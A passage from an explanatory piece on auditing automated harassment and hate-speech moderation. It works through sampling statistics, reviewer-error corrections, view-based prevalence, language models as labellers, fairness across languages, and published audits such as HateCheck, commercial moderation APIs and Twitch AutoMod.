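The auditors used ten times as many labels for recall as they did for precision, but the interval for recall is still more than three times as wide. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of missed posts. The 42,000 figure is also an estimate, but the uncertainty about precision moves recall by only about half a point in either direction.

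Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many randomly chosen posts people must label to estimate the share that break a rule to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. If 10% of posts break the rule, 865 labels are enough. At 1% it takes 9,508, and at 0.1% it takes 95,941. The same formula gives about 119,000 for the hypothetical platform, which is roughly a year's work for one person at a minute per post.

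People can mistake the proactive rate, which is easier to measure, for recall. The proactive rate is the share of the content a company acted on that it found before any user reported it. A platform that found and removed one post a day and ignored every user report could have a rate of 100%. Facebook (2021) put its rate at over 97%, but acknowledged that the figure leaves out whatever the company missed.

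### Sampling by classifier score

The auditors can get a more precise estimate from 10,000 labels by using the scores the classifier has already given to every post. Suppose 200,000 of the posts left up scored just below the removal threshold and contain 6,000 of the 8,000 missed violations, while the other 9,740,000 contain only 2,000. In stratified sampling, the auditors draw a separate random sample from each group (a stratum), estimate the number of violations in each, and add the two estimates.

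Auditors also have to decide how to divide the labels among the strata. The best allocation gives each stratum a share proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no label is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of posts in that stratum that break the rule.

| Stratum | Posts | Violations | p | Standard deviation | Posts × standard deviation | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
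| Near the threshold | 200,000 | 6,000 | 3% | 0.171 | 34,100 | 1,960 |
| All other posts left up | 9,740,000 | 2,000 | 0.021% | 0.0143 | 139,600 | 8,040 |

With this allocation, the standard error of the total is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the number of labels: (34,100 + 139,600) / √10,000, or about 1,740 missed posts. For a simple random sample of the same size, it would be about 2,820. The auditors would have had to label about 26,000 randomly chosen posts to match the stratified sample's precision. Stratifying narrows the 95% interval for recall to roughly 79% to 90%.

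The auditors need to spend four-fifths of the labels on posts that are almost all harmless, because some of the missed violations are among them. If the auditors searched only near the threshold, they would find 6,000 missed violations, overlook another 2,000, and report an inflated recall of 88%. Those 2,000 are also the most worrying, because the classifier rated them as very unlikely to be violations. They might be insults in slang that was absent from its training data.

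Even the stratified estimate depends heavily on luck in the larger group. The 8,040 labels there will probably turn up one or two violations, and each adds about 1,200 posts to the estimate. The chance of finding none is roughly one in five, and the standard formula would then estimate zero missed violations in that group, with zero uncertainty. Auditors who find none should instead report an upper limit, which here is about 3,600 missed violations.

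Auditors don't know the violation rates in advance, so they need a small pilot sample from each stratum to decide how many posts to label in each. Wei and colleagues add one imaginary violation and one imaginary permitted post to each pilot, so that a stratum still gets some labels if its pilot found no violations. They tested the approach on 1.7 million news comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. A simple keyword filter removed only 33% of the toxic comments, although its overall accuracy was nearly 95%. The best version of stratified sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate how many toxic comments the filter had missed.

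A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias it, since people still judge the posts and every post has a known chance of selection. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier on one Reddit forum and used it on six others, which reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%.

Their estimates of recall for personal attacks on those forums ranged from 10% on r/politics to 84% on r/legaladvice. These are upper bounds, because the researchers had no complete record of the removed comments and so counted every removal as correct. The confidence intervals also look far too narrow. On r/legaladvice, the researchers found six personal attacks among 400 comments and gave an interval of 81% to 86%, but with so few attacks, something like 70% to 93% would be more realistic. An internal auditor could at least look up the removed comments and check whether each removal was correct.

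### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that reviewers are always right. Two figures describe how often they are: sensitivity, the share of real violations that they mark as violations, and specificity, the share of permitted posts that they correctly pass. The rate they observe mixes real violations with mistakes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

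Solving for the true rate gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 article in epidemiology:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the reviewers of the 1,000 removed posts have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Correcting an observed precision of 70% for their errors gives (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.65 / 0.85, or 76%. About 765 of the 1,000 posts therefore broke the rule. The reviewers recognised 688 of them and wrongly marked 12 permitted posts as violations.

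The correction would turn a failure into a pass, since the criterion is 75%. But if the reviewers' sensitivity were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the corrected figure would be 74.7% and the system would fail. A product team that wanted to pass could probably find a reason to use 0.90. The auditors should therefore settle how to measure reviewer error before they see the result. On the hypothetical platform, they had experts check the labels first, so the 70% needs no correction.

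The same reviewers would be almost useless for the posts left up. In the random sample of 10,000, they would recognise about seven of the eight violations but wrongly mark about 500 permitted posts as violations, so they would report a violation rate of about 5% when the true rate is 0.08%. The formula can't reliably correct this estimate, because changing the assumed specificity by 0.1 percentage points would move the corrected rate by more than the true rate itself.

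Pinterest's staff had to account for labelling errors when they built a system to measure violations on their platform every day. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a labeller with a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about one false detection for every real one. Missed violations distort the estimate much less, since overlooking a tenth of them lowers it by about a tenth.

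The auditors can send the 500 or so posts marked as violations to a second reviewer and then a third. If the reviewers made mistakes independently, about 25 false alarms would survive the second review and about one would survive the third. But reviewers are likely to misjudge the same posts, so it is safer to have experts make the final decision, which is feasible for 500 posts but not for all 10,000.

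### Reference labels and disagreement

To measure reviewers' sensitivity and specificity, auditors need labels they trust more than the reviewers' own. Pinterest keeps a "golden set" of content for this purpose, labeled by specialists in its policies, who discuss any disagreements until they settle them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company expands the set by using a model to find items unlike those already in it, so that the specialists don't spend their limited time on familiar examples. The company doesn't change a version of the set after publishing it internally, and every label refers to a particular version of the policy.

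A golden set allows a fair comparison of two reviewers or two models, but it is unsuitable for estimating the error rates used in the correction formula. Pinterest deliberately fills it with rare and difficult cases, on which everyone makes more mistakes. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate those rates from a random part of the daily sample, which people check separately.

Agreement between reviewers is a different matter from correctness. Tian and colleagues measure it with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by chance:

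kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each mark 70% of the removed posts as violations and give the same answer on 85% of the removed posts. By chance alone they would agree on 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.64. Among posts left up, suppose each reviewer marks 5% as violations and they agree on 95%. Kappa falls to 0.47 even though they agree more often, because chance agreement is now 90.5%.

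According to Tian and colleagues, a low kappa means that the policy is ambiguous or the training has failed. High agreement combined with many errors against the golden set suggests that everyone has misunderstood the rule in the same way. The auditors might catch the outdated labelling guide this way, provided the experts who label the golden set aren't using it too.

Even well-trained reviewers will sometimes disagree, because reasonable people differ about when a joke becomes harassment. Suppose three reviewers judge each of the 1,000 removed posts. They all agree that 620 are violations and 230 are permitted, but they split over the other 150. A majority considers 80 of the disputed posts violations, which brings the total to 700, or 70%. Precision would be 62% counting only the unanimous violations, and 77% counting every post that at least one reviewer considered a violation. That range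 is much wider than the 3-point margin of error, and a larger sample wouldn't narrow it. The auditors should report the range alongside the 70% and send the disputed posts to the policy staff, who may be able to make the rule clearer.

Another option is to leave out the hard cases. When Meta measures how common bullying and harassment are, it counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. This probably makes the labels more consistent, but it leaves much bullying out of the published figure, such as a nickname that only one class of schoolchildren would recognise as an insult.

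### Prevalence by posts and by views

On the hypothetical platform, 0.5% of posts are harassment. Suppose the day's 10 million posts receive a billion views. The software removes 42,000 of the harassing posts after an average of five views each, and the 8,000 it misses get an average of 100 views each. Harassment accounts for about a million views, or 0.1% of the total. If one of the missed posts goes viral and gets another million views, prevalence by views doubles, while prevalence by posts stays the same.

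To measure prevalence by views, a company samples views instead of posts. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Facebook (2019) argued for this measure because a count of slow removals would miss harmful content that people saw but nobody detected or reported. Facebook's staff label a sample of the content that people saw, and Meta publishes the prevalence of each type of violation as a range. On Facebook, for example, 0.07% to 0.08% of views in the second quarter of 2026 were of adult nudity and sexual activity that broke the rules.

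YouTube has a similar measure, the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that the company samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions into a quarterly estimate, which excludes spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* says the company does not rely on the speed of removal because one video might stay up for more than a day and get only 100 views, while another gets thousands in the few hours before YouTube takes it down.

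Google also paid the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method. Barnett read company documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and analysed summary data, and called the approach "thoroughly sensible", according to Analysis Group's *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021). His review offers some reassurance about the statistics, but a sound sampling method can't correct for reviewers who misread the rules.

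An average over all views can also hide who sees the abuse. If 0.1% of views are of harassment, those views might be spread across all users or concentrated among a few. Ofcom noted in 2023 that the published figures contained little information about how exposure differed between age groups or countries, or how often people saw content that came close to breaking the rules. Prevalence by views also depends on the recommender system as well as on moderation. It can fall because the platform showed abusive posts to fewer people, even if the classifier caught no more of them, so auditors of the classifier still need to measure its recall.

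Pinterest's system combines sampling by views with the idea behind stratified sampling. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. Items without a score receive a typical one so that new content isn't left out. The analysts then weight each item by one divided by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. If x is an item's views, y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and q is its chance of selection on each draw, the estimate is:

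prevalence = sum of (x × y / q) / sum of (x / q)

Over a year, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Giving the risk score too much influence, however, makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues multiplied views by the fourth power of the risk score, and a fifth of the sampled items were violations. But the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score, because a few items that the model had rated as safe had very large weights.

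### Language models as labellers

Pinterest used to measure prevalence by the majority vote of three human reviewers, which was too expensive to do often. It now gives language models the policy and has them label the sample every day. Dobi and colleagues report a cost saving of more than tenfold, and Tian and colleagues report more than thirtyfold, but neither article gives the actual cost.

Both compare the models' accuracy with a single review by a trained non-expert. In Tian and colleagues' results for adult content, GPT-5 with a balanced prompt caught 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than the human reviewer, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with a balanced prompt, the differences were 22.5 and 47.7 points. Tian and colleagues describe the models' quality as on par with one non-expert, which is fair for GPT-5's overall accuracy, since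 it was 0.9 points better than the human's. But a labeller that wrongly flags so many permitted items would be a poor choice for measuring something rare, even if it makes fewer mistakes on ordinary content than on the difficult cases in the golden set.

Dobi and colleagues tested later models under two policies. For the first, they had tuned the prompts to keep false positives low, and they obtained these differences from a single human review, in percentage points:

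| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 |
| Majority of three language model calls | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. The three-model majority has an F1 score close to one person's, and under the second policy it was 0.6 points below the human baseline. The majority makes fewer false accusations than one person, which matters most when violations are rare. It also misses more violations, but the auditors can correct for that if they know how many it misses.

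However, Pinterest replaced the majority vote of three people rather than a single reviewer's judgment. That vote beat the majority of three model calls by 5.2 points on the F1 score under the first policy and by 3.3 under the second. The company gave up some accuracy on each label to get far more labels, far more often. That seems a reasonable trade for spotting changes in prevalence, but less reasonable for deciding whether a system has narrowly passed an audit. Pinterest staff wrote both articles, and the company keeps its absolute error rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how good the human baseline was.

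Unreliable labels can also add up to a plausible total. In Majumdar and colleagues' study of Bluesky, the best language model's flags would imply a prevalence of about 3.3%, not far from the 2.7% that the researchers found, because the violations it missed partly offset its false alarms. But nearly half of its flags were wrong, so an auditor who used them to check individual removals would badly misjudge the system.

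### When the labeller and the system share errors

Using a language model to audit another model is riskier if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the auditors of the harassment system replace their reviewers with a model trained on much of the same data as the system. The new model fails to detect 6,000 of the 8,000 violations the system missed, perhaps because they use coded insults that neither model can detect. It also labels half of the 18,000 wrongful removals as correct, but makes no other mistakes.

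| | Correct figure | Figure from the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 42,000 | 51,000 |
| Violations left up | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Precision | 70% | 85% |
| Recall | 84% | 96% |

The system now passes easily, and labelling more posts would only make the auditors more confident in the wrong answer. An ordinary test of the labeller would not reveal much either. The labeller recognises 44,000 of the 50,000 violations, a sensitivity of 88%, and its specificity is above 99.9%. Both figures look excellent because the harassment system also caught most of the violations and nearly all permitted posts are easy to classify.

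To expose the problem, people have to check the labeller separately on posts the system removed and posts it left up. Among the permitted posts that the system removed, the labeller's specificity is only 50%. With that specificity and a sensitivity of 1, the correction formula gives (0.85 + 0.50 − 1) / (1 + 0.50 − 1), or 70%, which is the correct precision. Among the violations left up, the labeller's sensitivity is 25%. Auditors can learn this only by having people search for rare violations among posts that both models passed, so the audit again needs much of the expensive human work.

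Pinterest's enforcement models help choose the sample but do not label it, and Pinterest never removes content based on the language model's labels. Human reviewers also review a random share of the sample. These precautions reduce the risk of shared errors, although two separately built models may still misread the same slang.

Meta is giving language models more of its review work and has also begun using AI tools to measure prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced the change in measurement in March and said that the next reports would reflect it. The following report, for the first half of 2026, attributes a drop in the prevalence of nudity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, to language models closing gaps in enforcement. This may well be right, but an auditor would still want human reviewers to label a sample from both periods, in case some of the decline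 came from the new way of measuring.

### Drift and repeated measurement

Users, models and rules all change, so the auditors have to repeat their measurements. When the results differ, they need to know whether the platform changed or their method did.

On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. It had given much the same explanation for several increases in the previous quarter and, in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), for a rise in violent content on Facebook. Better training means that the older figures were probably too low and are no longer comparable with the new ones. A company can make them comparable by having reviewers relabel some of the old sample under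 the new instructions.

Similarly, when a rule changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the golden set under the new policy so the company can see which items have moved from permitted to forbidden, or the reverse, before it changes enforcement. It then tests reviewers and models against only the new labels. If the hypothetical platform had done this when it relaxed the rule on insulting politicians, it would have noticed that its reviewers were still applying the old rule.

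Tian and colleagues also run two regular checks on the language model that measures prevalence. The first tests the model on the newest items in the golden set, where a drop in accuracy suggests that it can't handle new kinds of content. The second runs the same model with the same prompt on an old version of the set. Nothing in that test should have changed, so a different result points to a technical fault, such as a bug or an unnoticed update to other software.

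Measured precision can also change by chance. If auditors check 1,000 removed posts every month, two monthly estimates can easily differ by 4 points even when the true precision hasn't changed. With samples of that size, a real change would have to be about 6 points for auditors to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting a 3-point change, they would need to label about 3,700 posts a month. Precision can fall because harassment has become rarer, so auditors should check for this before they blame the classifier.

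With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. An employee gets an alert when prevalence moves by more than a set amount. The team then relabels the same sample and has specialists examine the items that contributed most to the change. Dobi and colleagues report that, in many policy areas, daily fluctuations come less from sampling error than from inconsistent labels and shifts in what people post, so collecting more labels often doesn't help.

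Brief failures need a separate check. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives during "a very brief period" at the end of 2025, but that its rate of mistakes was otherwise consistent. An auditor who drew all 1,000 posts from a single day each month would probably have missed it. Spreading the sample over the month would give a better average, but only about 33 posts would come from each day, too few to measure a short failure. The auditors should also watch the daily number of removals and draw an extra sample whenever it jumps.

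## Testing for unequal treatment and weak spots

The harassment system on the hypothetical platform wrongly removes 18,000 permitted posts a day, or 0.18% of them. This average rate could vary widely between groups of users, so the auditors sort the posts by language.

| Language | Permitted posts | Wrongly removed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 995,000 | 5,400 | 0.54% |
| Majority | 8,955,000 | 12,600 | 0.14% |
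| Both | 9,950,000 | 18,000 | 0.18% |

The minority language accounts for 10% of the permitted posts but 30% of the wrongful removals. A permitted post in that language has about a 0.54% chance of removal, compared with 0.14% in the majority language. A company that tracked only the overall rate could easily miss this disparity, because even if the minority-language rate doubled, the overall rate would rise only from 0.18% to 0.24%.

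### Equal precision and equal false positive rates

This may be because the classifier works less well in the minority language, but the auditors can't be sure until they know how much harassment there is in each language. In both of the two scenarios below, the system catches 84% of the harassment in each language.

| How common harassment is | Language | Harassing posts | Correctly removed | Wrongly removed | Precision |
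|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in both languages | Minority | 5,000 | 4,200 | 5,400 | 44% |
| | Majority | 45,000 | 37,800 | 12,600 | 75% |
| Higher in the minority language | Minority | 15,000 | 12,600 | 5,400 | 70% |
| | Majority | 35,000 | 29,400 | 12,600 | 70% |

If harassment is equally common in both languages, the system is clearly worse at the minority language, where most of its removals are mistakes. But if harassment makes up 1.5% of posts in the minority language and 0.4% in the majority language, precision and recall are the same for both. A product manager could then rightly say that the system treats the languages equally, because a removal is just as likely to be correct in either. A speaker of the minority language could also rightly object that people who write in it and break no rules are still almost four times as likely to lose a post.

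The conflict follows from the definitions of the measures:

false positive rate = recall × (harassing posts / permitted posts) × (1 − precision) / precision

If two groups have the same precision and recall but one has 3.9 times as many harassing posts for each permitted post, its false positive rate must also be 3.9 times as high, unless the system makes no wrongful removals.

If the company required a false positive rate of 0.18% in both languages and kept recall at 84%, the system would wrongly remove 1,800 posts in the minority language and 16,200 in the majority language. Precision would be 88% in the minority language and 64% in the majority language. To equalise precision as well as the false positive rate, the company would have to let recall differ. If recall stayed at 84% in the majority language, it would have to fall to 22% in the minority language. Nearly four-fifths of the harassment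 in the minority language would stay up, and many of its victims presumably speak that language too.

The auditors therefore need to choose in advance which measure matters most. The false positive rate probably better measures the burden on people who follow the rules, while precision shows how far the company can trust a removal. It makes sense to report both, along with recall and the rate of harassment in each language.

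That last figure is the hardest to get, because auditors have to search for missed violations in each language separately. It is also easy to get wrong. Reviewers who misread the minority language will mark some permitted posts as harassment, which makes harassment look more common and wrongful removals look rarer. If a company explains a gap by saying one group breaks the rules more often, fluent speakers should check the labels behind that claim.

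### Groups that the platform does not record

Software can usually detect a post's language, but few platforms know their users' ethnicity, religion or disabilities. Auditors can still compare posts by their content, such as the dialect they use or the group they mention. This is useful but indirect, since many posts that mention Muslims are by people who aren't Muslim.

They could also ask a random sample of users to volunteer the information for the audit alone. Wrongful removals are rare, so the sample would have to be large. At the rates in the first table, 100,000 permitted posts from each group would include about 540 wrongful removals in one group and 140 in the other. People who trust the company enough to answer may also differ from those who don't.

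Auditors can also guess each user's group from clues such as names or locations. Wrong guesses tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the posts attributed to a minority really came from the majority, the minority's false positive rate of 0.54% would appear as 0.46% (0.8 × 0.54% + 0.2 × 0.14%, where 0.14% is the majority's rate). Guessing also creates sensitive records about people who never agreed to it.

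Meta (2024) reported testing a method called Race Data Measurement to see whether it could measure differences in how its products work for people of different races and ethnicities. Meta published no results from the test in that report, but said it was exploring further options "while balancing privacy concerns".

### Paired posts

Auditors can test for unequal treatment without demographic data by writing pairs of posts that differ only in the group they name. For example, they might submit "My new neighbours are Muslim and they play music all night" and the same sentence with "Christian" in place of "Muslim". If the classifier gives one a much higher score, the group's name must be responsible.

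A difference in scores affects users only if the removal threshold lies between the two scores, so the auditors should also count the pairs in which the system removes one post and keeps the other. Suppose they test 1,000 pairs and find 50 such cases. In 40, the system removed only the post about Muslims, and in 10 only the post about Christians. If the group's name made no difference, the 50 should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. That calculation assumes the pairs are independent, so a thousand variations on three sentences would provide much weaker evidence.

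The two posts must also mean the same thing apart from the group. "They belong in the kitchen" is an insult when it refers to women but puzzling when it refers to men, so different scores would be appropriate. Paired posts are best for finding classifiers that treat the name of a group as a sign of abuse. They reveal little about how the system treats the group's members, who mostly write about things other than the group.

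### Short tests for single abilities

A classifier can perform well on average and still fail at something specific, such as recognising that a user is quoting abuse to condemn it. Software engineers look for such failures with functional tests, each of which checks one ability. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method to hate-speech classifiers. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. One complained that when people quote abuse to call it out, "that will get picked up by the system".

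HateCheck has 29 tests containing 3,728 short posts. Eighteen tests cover kinds of hate speech, and the other 11 contain harmless posts that resemble it. Five people checked each post, and the researchers dropped any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label. They then tested two classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and two commercial products: Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. Here is how often the systems gave the right answer on five of the tests:

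| Kind of post | Right answer | BERT classifiers | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 76% and 87% | 100% | 5% |
| Denial of a hateful statement, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Not hateful | 12% and 13% | 4% | 96% |
| Quoted hate that the writer condemns | Not hateful | 27% and 33% | 16% | 80% |
| Slur that members of a group have reclaimed | Not hateful | 33% and 40% | 28% | 19% |
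| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 21% and 59% | 84% | 100% |

SiftNinja appears to handle negation correctly, but only because it let most posts through, including direct threats. Perspective flagged every threat, but also nearly every post that denied a hateful statement. Auditors therefore have to read the results for hateful and harmless posts together.

Some of the tests are also small. The one for harmless words that look like slurs has only 30 posts, so Perspective's 63% and one BERT classifier's 67% differ by a single post. HateCheck also leaves out humour, because the interviewees and earlier researchers disagreed about when a joke is hateful. A good result means only that a system avoided these particular mistakes, and it doesn't measure how common such posts are on a real platform.

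The auditors of the harassment system would need to relabel HateCheck's posts and add tests for their own policy. Röttger and colleagues label "I will hurt you" as non-hateful because it threatens an individual rather than a protected group, but a harassment rule would probably forbid it. The auditors could also run the classifier on fifty crude insults to politicians, which the platform's rule now permits, to check quickly whether it still follows the old labelling guide.

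Tests in English don't reveal much about how a system performs in other languages, and translating them is not enough. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. It contains 36,582 posts, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

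*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to help choose the protected groups, so people living with HIV appear in the Philippine and Vietnamese tests but not in the Thai ones. Native speakers checked 16,415 posts, and the researchers kept the 13,579 that passed every check, including unanimous agreement on the label. The classifiers had the most trouble with slang. In one place the article lists Tagalog as the language they handled worst, and in another it lists Vietnamese.

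Ng and colleagues also used a language model to generate another 19,802 posts, which were longer and more colloquial. Native speakers checked only 400 of these. An internal team could produce tests for dozens of languages this way, but it would risk testing the classifier on another model's imitation of how people talk.

Language models don't necessarily solve the problem of quoted abuse. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. On posts that quote hate in order to condemn it, Llama 3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. This was each model's worst result, and only Mistral did better than Perspective, which was wrong on 84% of such posts in 2020. Newer and larger models may well do better, and a platform replacing its classifier with a language model could test this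 in an afternoon.

### Five commercial services

Many platforms buy moderation software from other companies. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five paid and free services that score text: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries. They compared the services on existing collections of posts, ran paired tests, and examined which words caused the mistakes.

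The comparison used about 105,000 English posts from four datasets, and half of the posts were hateful. The results varied greatly with the type of post. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments, and its hate speech is mostly explicit. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written text that expresses prejudice without slurs.

| Service | Harmless posts flagged, Civil Comments | Hateful posts missed, Civil Comments | Harmless posts flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful posts missed, ToxiGen |
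|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33.2% is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues also give its accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, that would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. If so, Google missed the fewest, though only by flagging a great many harmless posts.

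Results also differed widely depending on which group a post mentioned. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless posts. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Google may have chosen to be cautious because it assumed people would review the flagged posts. They worry that reviewers would trust the software too readily, and that some customers would have no reviewers.

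These error rates depend on thresholds that a customer could change. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen posts, but it would have missed fewer with a lower threshold. Its scores were more informative than the miss rate suggests, since a randomly chosen hateful post would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time.

For the paired tests, Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of marginalised groups with those of dominant ones in 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. References to most marginalised groups received higher hate scores than references to the corresponding dominant group, though the difference was often small. The difference was largest and most consistent for LGBTQIA+ people, and the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale. References to Latino people mostly received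 slightly lower scores than references to white people. OpenAI's service appeared the least biased in these tests.

A classifier might learn this from its training data. In HateXplain, the dataset of real posts the researchers used for the pairs, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral name for a marginalised group were labelled as hate speech. A model trained on posts like these could reduce its errors by treating the name itself as evidence of hate.

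To find out why posts were misclassified, the team masked words in them and measured how the scores changed. Two researchers then sorted 928 wrongly flagged posts and 1,086 missed ones by type of mistake. Neutral statements that named a group made up 6% to 27% of the wrongly flagged posts, depending on the service, and condemnations of hate made up 6% to 9%. The researchers also judged 2% to 13% of the posts labeled harmless to be hateful, so some of the apparent errors were correct decisions.

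Dialect is one of the oldest concerns about these systems. Early studies found that common features of African American English were associated with hate speech labels in training data. In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues coded, dialect accounted for 1% of Google's wrongly flagged posts and 5% to 7% of the other services'. The problem had evidently not disappeared by 2024. These figures are shares of all wrongly flagged posts, so they don't show how often the services wrongly flag people who use a dialect. If only 1% of the harmless posts were in a dialect, a 7% share of the mistakes would be disproportionately high.

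### AutoMod on Twitch

Twitch is a live video platform where viewers talk in a text chat. Its AutoMod tool holds back messages according to settings each streamer chooses. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod on the live service. They created channels that nobody else could see, posted messages from one automated account, and used two others to record which messages appeared and which AutoMod stopped.

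The main test used more than 107,000 comments from four datasets, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting. Including later experiments, the team sent around 300,000 messages in December 2024 and January 2025. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages. On a dataset written to fool classifiers, it caught 41% of the hateful messages but also blocked 41% of the harmless ones. On two datasets of implicit hate, which mostly avoids slurs, it caught 6% and 7%.

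Shukla and colleagues suspected that AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hate, so they replaced the ordinary names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages it had missed. AutoMod then stopped all of them. They also had a language model write harmless sentences, some educational or supportive, around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod stopped 89.5% of these at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Twitch's guidelines allow some otherwise forbidden words when people clearly use them in an empowering way, so AutoMod was not applying the written policy.

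AutoMod also appeared to judge each message in isolation. It stopped 35 of 100 hateful messages, and when the researchers mixed in 100 harmless ones, it stopped the same 35. The test was limited because the messages did not form a real conversation.

On ToxiGen, AutoMod caught a smaller share of the hateful posts than any of the five commercial services had, although the two teams may have used different selections from that dataset. Several language models given Twitch's guidelines also did better than AutoMod on the data Shukla and colleagues used. But live chat needs decisions almost immediately, so a slower model might not be practical for every message.

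The datasets contain far more hate than an ordinary chat, and many of their harmless messages closely resemble hate speech, so they can't show what a typical viewer would see. AutoMod's precision of 56% in the test could be much higher or lower on a real channel. Streamers can also add their own lists of forbidden words and appoint moderators, so a message that gets past AutoMod may still be removed.

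Both audits also looked at altered text. Some small changes that preserved the meaning made AutoMod far less effective, though it was more robust for the most notorious slurs. Misspelt or altered words caused few of the mistakes that Hartmann and colleagues examined in the commercial services.

### What an internal team could test

Neither team could see inside the systems it tested. Some messages on Twitch disappeared without reaching either of the recording accounts. Shukla and colleagues inferred that an undocumented filter had removed them before AutoMod could act, mostly for containing certain slurs. More than half of the messages expressing hate about sex, gender or sexuality disappeared this way. A Twitch employee could look up which filter had stopped each message and then check whether the list of forbidden words covered some groups better than others.

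Outsiders also face practical obstacles. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts, probably as suspected fraud, so they had to create 30. Perspective limited Hartmann and colleagues to one query a second, so part of their work took two weeks of continuous requests. Internal auditors could run the same tests on a private copy of the system, with no risk of exposing users to abuse. They could also repeat the tests before every new release and keep the results on altered text confidential, since publishing them would show people how to evade the filter.

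More importantly, internal auditors could test the posts that people actually write. On the hypothetical platform, they can draw a sample from each language, see the exact score and threshold, and follow each post through human review and appeal. If the classifier flags too many posts in the minority language but fluent reviewers restore them within minutes, users suffer much less than the classifier's error rate suggests. If the reviewers don't know the language, they may confirm the mistakes. Outside auditors who test only the software can't tell these situations apart.

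An internal team should still use artificial tests, because rare but important kinds of post may not turn up in a random sample. It should hide some of the test posts from the engineers. Otherwise they could train the classifier on them, and its test results would improve even if it still failed on similar posts by real users.

### Arabic and Hebrew at Meta

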